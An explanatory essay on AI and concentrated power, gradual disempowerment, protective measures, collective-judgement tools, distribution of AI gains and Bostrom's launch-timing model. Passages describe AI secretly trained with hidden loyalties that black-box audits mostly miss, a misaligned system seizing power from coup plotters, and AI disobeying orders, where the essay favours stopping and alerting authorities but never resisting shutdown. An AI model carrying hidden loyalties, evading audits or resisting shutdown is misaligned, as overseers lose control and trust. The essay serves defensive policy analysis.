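Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to him personally. A company executive could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to the executive, then sell them to the army. Or a group could keep exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

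The forum essay *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that Anthropic's Mythos Preview has made a coup by hacking more plausible, because fewer and less skilled people could now disrupt vital networks at a decisive moment. This is a fair conclusion about disruption, but a group that had knocked out the power grid would still need people to obey its orders. The danger would be much greater once armies relied on autonomous weapons, because hackers could then take control of the weapons that had replaced soldiers.

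*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts a permanent catastrophe from concentrated power must also explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and his co-authors have a good answer for a single country, since strikes, mutinies and court rulings all depend on people the plotters would no longer need. Their answer is weaker for the world, because other countries would survive the coup. It would permanently damage humanity's prospects only if the new rulers could also dominate their rivals or if similar coups succeeded elsewhere.

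People plotting a coup with AI would also have to trust it completely. In the online discussion *AI enabled coups*, one commenter argues that they would make it easy for a misaligned system to seize power, because they couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If so, a coup could also lead to humans losing control of AI, and technical safety work that exposes disloyal systems would help guard against both.

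Even less advanced AI can strengthen a ruler. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarians, such as centralised personal data, heavy reliance on automation and gaps in oversight, appear in democracies too. These features don't require highly accurate or advanced AI. A ruler who automates half of the police's surveillance work still needs officers to do the rest, but has fewer people to persuade or frighten.

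### Could influence drain away without a coup?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss that needs no plotters. Their argument has six steps:

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
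3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The losses reinforce each other. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that raise its profits further.
6. If enough influence disappears, people can no longer command resources or change course, and may eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive.

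A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It would have less reason if most of its revenue came from a few owners of data centres. Oil states are the closest existing comparison, but the evidence from them is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with authoritarian rule, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that oil wealth did not generally cause authoritarian rule. Retired people in most democracies do little paid work and still win generous pensions by voting. However, they have the support of workers who expect to retire one day, and they would lack that support in a country where almost nobody worked.

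*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most detailed case against the argument. It argues that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, land and machines, so the income would go to human owners. Governments could tax any money that AI systems somehow earned for themselves. People would also remain the customers for AI-produced films, news and ideas, so they could reject a culture that harmed them. If AI were truthful and obedient, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would get plenty of warning before they lost control themselves. They would have strong reason to cooperate to prevent that, and their small number would make cooperation feasible. The essay tentatively estimates that, if technical alignment were solved, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe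 caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to step 6 as Kulveit and colleagues state it, but it's much less reassuring for anyone outside those few dozen people. The essay finds their argument far more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a rich minority kept theirs.

The economic disagreement depends on whether any wealth ends up outside human ownership. Suppose people hold 90% of all wealth and AI-run organisations with no human owner hold 10%. Both earn 10% a year, but people spend half of their return while the organisations reinvest everything. After 50 years, people would own only about 47%. A tax on the organisations could prevent this, so the outcome depends on whether people still control the government that sets it.

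The point about culture assumes that people's wants stay their own, but Großmann warns that AI might gradually make people more comfortable with letting machines decide. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar future where most people choose flattering AI systems that play down the danger, and treat warnings from the rest as an attack on their status. Customers would still be in charge of such a market, but would use it to give up control.

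Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also criticises the theory from a sociological perspective, objecting that it includes only feedback that makes things worse and omits resistance. People organise against technologies they fear, and may do so before the change arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries. History supports this, but strikes worked because employers needed the strikers, so resistance is likely to succeed only if it starts while people can still withhold something others need.

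There are also signs that many people would not resist. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) reported the views of 386 experts, whose greatest worry was a loss of human agency. Many wrote that most people would passively accept AI's influence. The centre chose whom to consult, so these opinions show what worries such experts but can't measure how the public will behave.

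### Which protections would help?

| Protection | What it mainly guards against | Technical work it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Coups by officials and commanders | A lot: training, and tests against people who try to override it |
| Checks for hidden loyalties | Coups by developers, spies or suppliers | A lot: no reliable test of a finished model exists |
| Shared access to the best models | A decisive advantage for one group | Some: secure access and monitoring for misuse |
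| Separation of powers inside AI companies | Coups by executives | Some: logs and permissions that senior staff can't change alone |
| Rights that don't depend on work | Gradual loss of influence | Little |

**Refusing illegal orders.** In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the person they work for. They build on the law that governs human agents, who remain responsible for crimes they commit while acting for an employer. Governments could write this requirement into contracts for military and administrative AI systems, then test the systems with simulated orders to arrest legislators or ignore a court.

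Laws written for people may fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software, and that an act that is harmless when one person does it may cause damage when AI does it at enormous speed and scale. Rulers can also change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's approval. An AI that followed only the letter of the current law would have obeyed him from then on. Designers could instead make military systems refuse to help anyone abolish elections or courts, even if a new law allows it.

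That would give the AI more room for judgement, but a system that disobeys whenever it thinks an order is illegitimate is harder to correct if its judgement is wrong. A reasonable compromise is for it to stop work and alert several independent authorities, but never to resist being switched off. This would protect people about as well as a soldier's refusal to fight, without the risk of the AI attacking those in charge of it.

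**Finding hidden loyalties.** Training an AI to obey the law is not a safeguard if someone has secretly trained it to make exceptions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question small open-weight models mostly missed a hidden loyalty trained into them, while checks of the training data worked better. Armies should ask suppliers for records of how they trained a model, as well as the chance to question it. Buying from several suppliers would also help, because one hidden loyalty would then affect only part of the force.

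**Sharing the best models.** If legislatures, courts and opposition parties can use models as capable as the government's, they have a better chance of noticing and resisting an attempt to seize power. Publishing the models' parameters would give them that access, but it would give criminals the same access. One compromise is to give defenders early access, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing does for partners including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* welcomes the project but objects that a private company decided, by its own criteria, who deserved protection. A country that can't defend its networks without an American company's permission is also not fully sovereign. A law could set the criteria and guarantee access for certain public bodies, including ones that the government in power dislikes.

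**Dividing power inside companies.** An executive who can retrain a company's best model alone and delete the record could train it to secretly serve them. Companies could require several people to approve such changes and send a record of each change to the board and outside auditors. But formal rules may not decide who is in charge. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Staff could overrule the board because the company couldn't run without them. They will lose that power as AI takes over their work, so companies and legislators should put checks in place while employees can still insist on them.

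**Rights that don't depend on work.** Even when nobody needs their labour, people will need votes, independent courts and a right to some income, whether through public ownership, taxes or shares. Constitutions can make such rights hard to repeal, but someone must still enforce them. If officials and police are automated, these rights will depend on AI that follows the law, including court rulings against its own government. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work on gradual loss of power until the problems appear, when people will understand them better and have stronger AI to help. Waiting is sensible for the details of tax policy but risky for constitutional rights, because people are more likely to win those while governments still depend on workers.

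### Can AI improve collective judgement?

Protections also depend on people noticing danger and agreeing on a response. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argue for speeding up AI applications that help with this, including forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation. Funders could pay for training data and finished products instead of waiting for the market. A small head start could matter a great deal if it means a tool arrives just before a dangerous capability instead of just after.

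Forecasting has the clearest measurements of how AI compares with people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests both on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It uses the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101, and "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. AI has also done well in open tournaments, with a system from the British company Mantic finishing eighth in the Metaculus Cup in the summer of 2025, ahead of most of the human entrants.

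A forecast is useful only if it improves someone's decision. *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, randomly assigned 991 people to different AI assistants and gave them six forecasting questions. Those with a leading model were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker one. But one of the leading assistants had instructions to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before, and it helped about as much as the one instructed to forecast well. So people may benefit from having information and someone to argue with, even when the advice is poor. The result also suggests that they don't easily recognise a badly designed adviser. The questions had clear answers that were known soon afterwards, so the findings may not apply to questions such as whether an AI system will escape in five years.

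AI can help groups find common ground too. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several joint statements, predicted how each member would rank them and used a voting rule to choose one. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and that agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

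The human mediators were other participants, so the experiment doesn't show that AI outperforms professional mediators. Participants also didn't have to live with a binding decision. The system doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Still, it could let thousands of people contribute to a draft law in the time a citizens' assembly now needs for a few dozen, and each person could check whether the result reflected what they wrote.

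Fact-checking by AI worked well in one experiment but not in another. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports that their belief fell by about 20% on average and that the effect lasted at least two months. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 people news headlines, some with a fact-check by ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its checks did not make people significantly better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. A long conversation that answers someone's own reasons may work better than a fact-check attached to a headline.

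Negotiation is the least developed of these uses. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT described a competition in which participants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents reached more deals and did better overall, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Two governments could use such agents to look for limits on AI that both would accept. But a government with a better agent could also exploit the other, so each would want its own. Diplomats would still have to decide what to reveal to their agent.

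### Will manipulators benefit first?

AI that can argue someone out of a conspiracy theory can also help a propagandist. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

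An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain to find out what makes AI persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and they also tended to make more false ones. A campaign that cares only about winning therefore has a reason to accept less accuracy, while an honest institution has to give up some persuasiveness.

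Costello and other researchers then tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), they told GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A version without safeguards increased belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it reduced belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. But a second conversation could undo the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theory.

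None of these experiments shows that AI can swing an election. Researchers paid most of the participants to read the arguments, whereas voters can stop reading whenever they like. But AI could still change votes on a worrying scale. Suppose a conversation costs 5 cents and changes one vote in 100. Ten million conversations would cost $500,000 and change 100,000 votes, if a campaign could get that many people to take part. Rival campaigns would buy the same tools, which might cancel out some of the effect. However, a government that controlled the main AI services could deny them to its opponents.

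Manipulators can probably use AI for mass persuasion before honest institutions can. They can use an ordinary model today and don't need to prove that its claims are true, while a ministry or court has to test a tool, buy it and earn the public's trust. Honest institutions have better prospects in forecasting and drafting agreements, because they choose the tool themselves and can compare its results with what happened or with what people wrote. Funders who want to help these institutions act first should therefore pay for adoption and testing in public bodies as well as for better models. They should also be wary of relying on one supplier, since whoever runs a service that millions trust for facts could remove the instruction to be accurate without telling its users.

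## How could the gains from AI reach everyone?

Sharing the gains from AI can mean using it to make people healthier, better educated and less poor now. It can also mean keeping them secure if AI makes their labour worth much less. An AI tutor that teaches a girl algebra serves the first aim, but it won't support her if employers later stop hiring people for what they know. A monthly payment serves the second aim by giving her an income if that happens.

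Markets alone may not bring the gains from AI to everyone, because companies build products for customers who can pay, and the poorest people can't pay much. *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes a pilot in Rwanda in which voice messages, which suit people who read little, were slow and unreliable. The models also had far more information about the capital, Kigali, than about the villages where the users lived. Fixing these problems would take recordings and local data, and a company might never earn back the cost of collecting them.

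The second failure concerns insurance and ownership. A private insurer can cover a worker against an accident but would struggle to cover the collapse of a whole occupation, because everyone in it would claim at once. Most people also get their share of the economy's output through wages. If that income moved to the owners of chips and models, most of it would go to people who are already rich. The richest tenth of American households own about nine tenths of the shares that households hold.

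### Better treatment plans, but not measurably better health

The best evidence on health in a poorer country comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda first tried software with fixed rules, which gave reminders about common conditions but could not handle the variety of cases. Its replacement, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the officer's notes during the visit and alerts the officer to possible errors. According to the development news site Devex, OpenAI and Penda reported in July 2025 that the tool had reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% across nearly 40,000 visits.

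A randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), then tested whether patients recovered better. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher when the officer had AI. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so there may be a modest benefit or none.

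Better plans did not lead to a clear gain in health, probably for several reasons. Most patients recover whatever the officer does. If AI had prevented 13% of treatment failures, matching the earlier fall in treatment errors, it would have helped fewer than three patients in every 1,000, too few for this trial to detect. Officers also often ignored the advice. Experts examined 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet officers followed it fully only 20% of the time. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Patients with fever were about as likely to get the right decision on antibiotics in both groups.

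The tool may still be worth having. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, not counting computers, training and support, while spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so a worse clinic might gain more, but it might also lack the drugs and staff to act on good advice. *AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare* (2026), a trial registered in August, will test AI assistance with village doctors in China.

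### When does an AI tutor help?

Researchers usually report learning in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.25 moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) found a gain of that size in a trial of 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. In half of the classes, pairs of students shared a device to use Google's Gemini model in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced each topic and led a discussion afterwards. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and ran the exams. Since the other classes had ordinary lessons, the trial can't separate the effect of the model from that of tablets and working in pairs.

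Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

Two other African trials had encouraging results. In Nigeria, six weeks of teacher-guided sessions with Microsoft Copilot raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations. In Ghana, students who used a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp for eight months improved by 5.1 points on a 35-question test, while those without it improved by 2.1. However, a quarter of the Ghanaian students dropped out of the study because they attended school irregularly, so the result may not hold for the children who most need help.

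Larger trials elsewhere have been less encouraging. In *Putting AI to the Test* (2026), Ma, Feng and colleagues assigned 8,647 primary school pupils in rural China to software that used AI to personalise exercises, similar software without personalisation, or other activities. The AI version did not significantly improve achievement, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but trivial gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year test in Tennessee of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches students instead of giving them answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as they do with practice on the same website without AI.

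The median student in Tennessee wrote to the tutor on a third of practice days, and students consulted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports even lower use among younger American pupils, nearly half of whom never used an AI reading programme when left to work alone. Sitting a human helper beside them added only one to four minutes of use a week. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers built the lessons around the AI, and 69% of students used it for the full 12 hours requested.

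Using AI more can also make students learn less. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Students with unrestricted access solved 48% more practice problems correctly but scored 17% worse than others on an exam taken without GPT-4. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) also found that results varied with how students used AI. Among 211 American undergraduates, AI access raised test scores by 0.28 standard deviations at first and 0.21 a week later, but the gains faded for students who had AI write their essays. The students chose how to use it, so those who delegated the writing may have differed in other ways.

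The effect on students also depends on which chatbot they use. In a trial with 2,440 secondary students, *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) found that a chatbot built around the curriculum made students more likely to finish their course modules, while a general one made them less likely to. A ministry that buys everyone a chatbot subscription may therefore get little for its money, and would do better to pay for teacher training and lesson plans as well as the software. *Learning with Machines* (Chen, 2026), registered in July, is a more intensive test, with two hours of structured AI tutoring a day in eight rural middle schools.

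### Can AI raise the incomes of poor people?

There is less evidence on incomes. In a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, an AI business adviser had no average effect, according to *Verified, not generated* (2026). It helped those whose businesses had been doing well and hurt those who had been struggling. This resembles the pattern in Sierra Leone and suggests that AI advice can widen gaps when people need skill to judge it.

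Digital tools simpler than AI can help poor people. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025) reports a trial with 13,675 rice farmers in India who received farming advice by phone. They harvested slightly more rice and were much less likely to lose their crop. AI might make such advice more specific, but the service first needed correct local information.

AI can also help governments find people who need money. During the pandemic, Togo used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to choose who received emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues found in 2022 that this method wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer people than choosing the poorest areas would have. A full register of households would have worked better, but Togo didn't have one.

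### Is AI already taking jobs?

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment comes from payroll records covering millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

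Critics challenged the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). One objection is that the fall could be explained by the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and by cutbacks at technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology companies. They concede that some of the gap began before ChatGPT, that it shrinks when they account for workers' education, and that it is smaller in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the fall.

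There is little sign of mass job losses across the economy. In the same payroll records, total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. They reported in 2026 that over 80% saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity in the previous three years, but that the executives expected to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though they too saw hints of slower hiring of young people. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and Britain.

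These findings are compatible, because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce. They justify helping young people into work now. They don't show that labour is about to lose its value, but they can't rule it out, because they describe the effects of systems much weaker than those developers are trying to build.

### Who would pay, and who would receive?

| Measure | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who receives |
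|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Taxpayers | Meeting a condition such as residence or low income | Everyone, or only the poorest |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers, or employers and workers through a levy | Losing a job and taking a worse-paid one | The worker, for a limited time |
| Tax on capital or computation | Companies and shareholders, or data-centre operators | Profits, dividends and sales of assets, or each unit of computing | The government, which decides how to spend it |
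| Public investment fund | The government, or companies that give it shares | The fund's returns, or a fixed share of its value each year | Citizens, through dividends or public services |
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that have signed it | Profits above a set share of world output | People anywhere, through an independent distributor |

If a worker loses a $60,000 job and finds one that pays $40,000, **wage insurance** that covers half of the difference would pay $10,000 a year, perhaps for two years. The United States had a small programme like this for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the programme paid for itself. But wage insurance wouldn't help the young people in the payroll study, who weren't hired in the first place,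 and it only works if there are new jobs to take.

**Taxes on capital or computation.** Payroll taxes bring in about a third of US federal revenue, so a fall in wages would reduce the government's income when more people needed help. A tax on profits or dividends would replace some of the lost revenue and fall mainly on the companies that gain most, though companies can move profits abroad on paper. Data centres are harder to move or hide than profits, so computation is easier to tax. But a tax on computation would charge a hospital reading scans at the same rate as a company mass-producing advertisements, and officials would have to keep adjusting the rate as chips improved.

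**Public investment funds.** Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce employment overall. But a fund takes a long time to build. One that spent 4% of its value annually would need $8.5 trillion to pay 340 million Americans $1,000 each a year. Politicians can also cut the payments, as Alaska's governor did in 2016 when he halved the dividend to help fill a budget gap.

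The amount any of these could pay depends on AI profits and the number of people who share them. Suppose AI companies make $1 trillion a year in profit and a government collects 20% of it, or $200 billion. That would give about $590 a year to each of 340 million Americans, or about $24 to each of the world's 8.2 billion people. If it went only to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would get $250, which would make a real difference to someone living on less than $3 a day. Paying every American $1,000 a month at the same 20% tax rate would take about $20 trillion a year in AI profits, two thirds of what the American economy produces now.

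A national government would probably spend the revenue from a tax on AI at home, so the tax would do little for countries without AI companies. Those countries may also lose the most from AI. Many hope to grow richer by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers, as other countries have, and automation could make that labour worthless.

### How the Windfall Clause works

To reach those countries, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract now to give away part of any extraordinary profits later. Under its sample formula, which works like income tax bands, a company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

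World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a company with profits of $2.4 trillion (2% of the total) would pay about $250 billion, or $31 for each person in the world. But a company that earned $1 trillion, as in the earlier example, would pay only $8.8 billion, or about $1 per person.

The low rates are partly deliberate. American directors have a duty to act in their company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they can meet it while making a promise that earns goodwill now and will probably never cost much. The small payments in the second band are meant to test the system, and would also make it harder for a company to deny later that it had meant to be bound.

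The clause's formula works well only if one or two companies earn nearly all the profits. One company earning 9% of world output would owe about $1.9 trillion a year, while ten companies earning 0.9% each would make the same total profit and owe less than $100 billion between them. Governments could correct this by applying the bands to the whole industry's profits, but that would be a compulsory tax, not an agreement companies could choose to sign.

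A company may also withdraw a voluntary promise before it has to keep it. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead. That stake may turn out to be worth more, but the public had no say in the exchange. O'Keefe and colleagues want a contract with an outside distributor partly so that a company cannot change the terms by itself.

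### What the guaranteed-income trial can and cannot show

Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues ran one of the largest American trials of guaranteed income, which Sam Altman and OpenAI partly funded. They gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison.

Their 2024 paper on employment found that people who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less and were two percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. Their incomes, not counting the payments, fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the comparison group, so most of the $12,000 a year was still a net gain. They did not find better jobs, and mostly used the extra time for leisure. A companion paper found that stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement then faded.

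This is good evidence about a temporary payment to a few people in an economy with plenty of jobs. Recipients knew the money would end after three years, so they had a reason to stay employed. Payments to a thousand people across two states can't raise rents or prices, as payments to everyone might. The scheme also didn't rely on taxing the participants' neighbours.

The fall in working hours, the result that drew most attention, would hardly matter in an economy that no longer needed human labour. The important questions there would be whether $1,000 a month was enough with no wage on top, how people would spend their days when none of their friends had jobs, and whether voters who paid little tax could stop a government from cutting the payment. No trial of this kind could answer them. Retired people and the unemployed offer some clues about life without work, but retired people usually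 feel they have earned their rest, and others agree, while the unemployed live among people who work.

### Would sharing the gains make a catastrophe less likely?

One argument for a windfall clause, in which AI companies commit in advance to share extremely large profits, is that it would give developers less reason to race. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that expected to share in a rival's success would fear losing less, and so have less reason to neglect safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the clause to that model and finds that companies often have good reason to sign a version strong enough to make the race much safer. In the model, companies often become more willing to sign as they learn who is ahead, and they have no reason to leave once they have signed.

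The size of the effect depends on how much the loser receives. In the original model with two teams and full enmity, making a rival's safe victory a tenth as good as one's own would reduce the chance of disaster from 50% to about 44%. Making it half as good would remove the danger. That would require far more generous terms than those in the sample formula, which gives away about a tenth of a $2.4 trillion profit and spreads it over the whole world. The analysis also assumes one winner and leaves competitors in other countries for later research. Sharing profits would not give Chinese and American leaders the military strength and independence they want in addition to money.

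The second argument is that fairer sharing would prevent unrest, and there is some evidence for this. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found in 2021 that support for the Nazi party rose more in German districts that had deeper spending cuts and tax rises in the early 1930s. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston found that cash payments to poor families in the Philippines reduced conflict in their villages. But how a government shares money can matter as much as whether it does. The same researchers found that another Philippine aid programme, which paid for local building projects, increased violence, apparently because insurgents tried to sabotage it.

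Critics reply that sharing the gains reduces existential danger only weakly and slowly, and they are mostly right about loss of control and misuse. A monthly payment doesn't make an AI system obey or stop someone from building a virus. The Windfall Clause would pay out large sums only after a company had built something extraordinarily powerful, so until then only the promise of payment could affect anyone's behaviour. There is a better case that sharing the gains protects against concentrated power and gradual disempowerment, since people with a secure income can afford to strike, sue or support an opposition party, provided the government can't cut off that income for doing so.

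Sharing the gains from AI could speed up the race to develop it. If a public fund held mainly AI companies' shares, every voter would have a reason to want those companies to grow faster, and a government that relied on the dividends might hesitate to halt a dangerous model. A fund could weaken these incentives by investing in thousands of companies across many industries and countries, as Norway's oil fund does.

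## Is faster AI worth the risk to people alive today?

Anyone who dies before the gains from AI arrive gets nothing from them, however fairly people share them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Each year of delay would lead to more deaths if the superintelligence worked as hoped, but would save lives if it were going to kill everyone.

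In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out which consideration should take priority. He calls building superintelligence "more like undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on the choice, including every later generation that extinction would prevent. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all 62 million deaths a year. If only today's 8.2 billion people count, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If a trillion future people count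 equally, a reduction of 0.006 points is enough. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile on the impersonal view, but he leaves that view out of the new paper.

### When would launching raise life expectancy?

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

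Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching now then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

where m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m1 is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

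If medical advances add only 20 years of life, raising the total from 40 to 60, the limit falls to 33% (1 − 40/60), or to 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. They don't show that anyone should accept a 90% risk if a few years of work could reduce it, so Bostrom adds time to the model.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting another year makes the launch safer, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime, and they lose the long life that a successful launch would have given them. So waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as the year's fall in risk is larger than 2.5% times the chance that a launch now would succeed.

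If the risk that launching the AI kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points, while the loss from the delay is equivalent to about 1.25 points. After 9.4 years the risk is down to about 19%. Another year would lower it by about 2 points, but the loss from the delay would be about as large, so the best time to launch is at 9.4 years.

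The table gives the best wait for some of Bostrom's other cases.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
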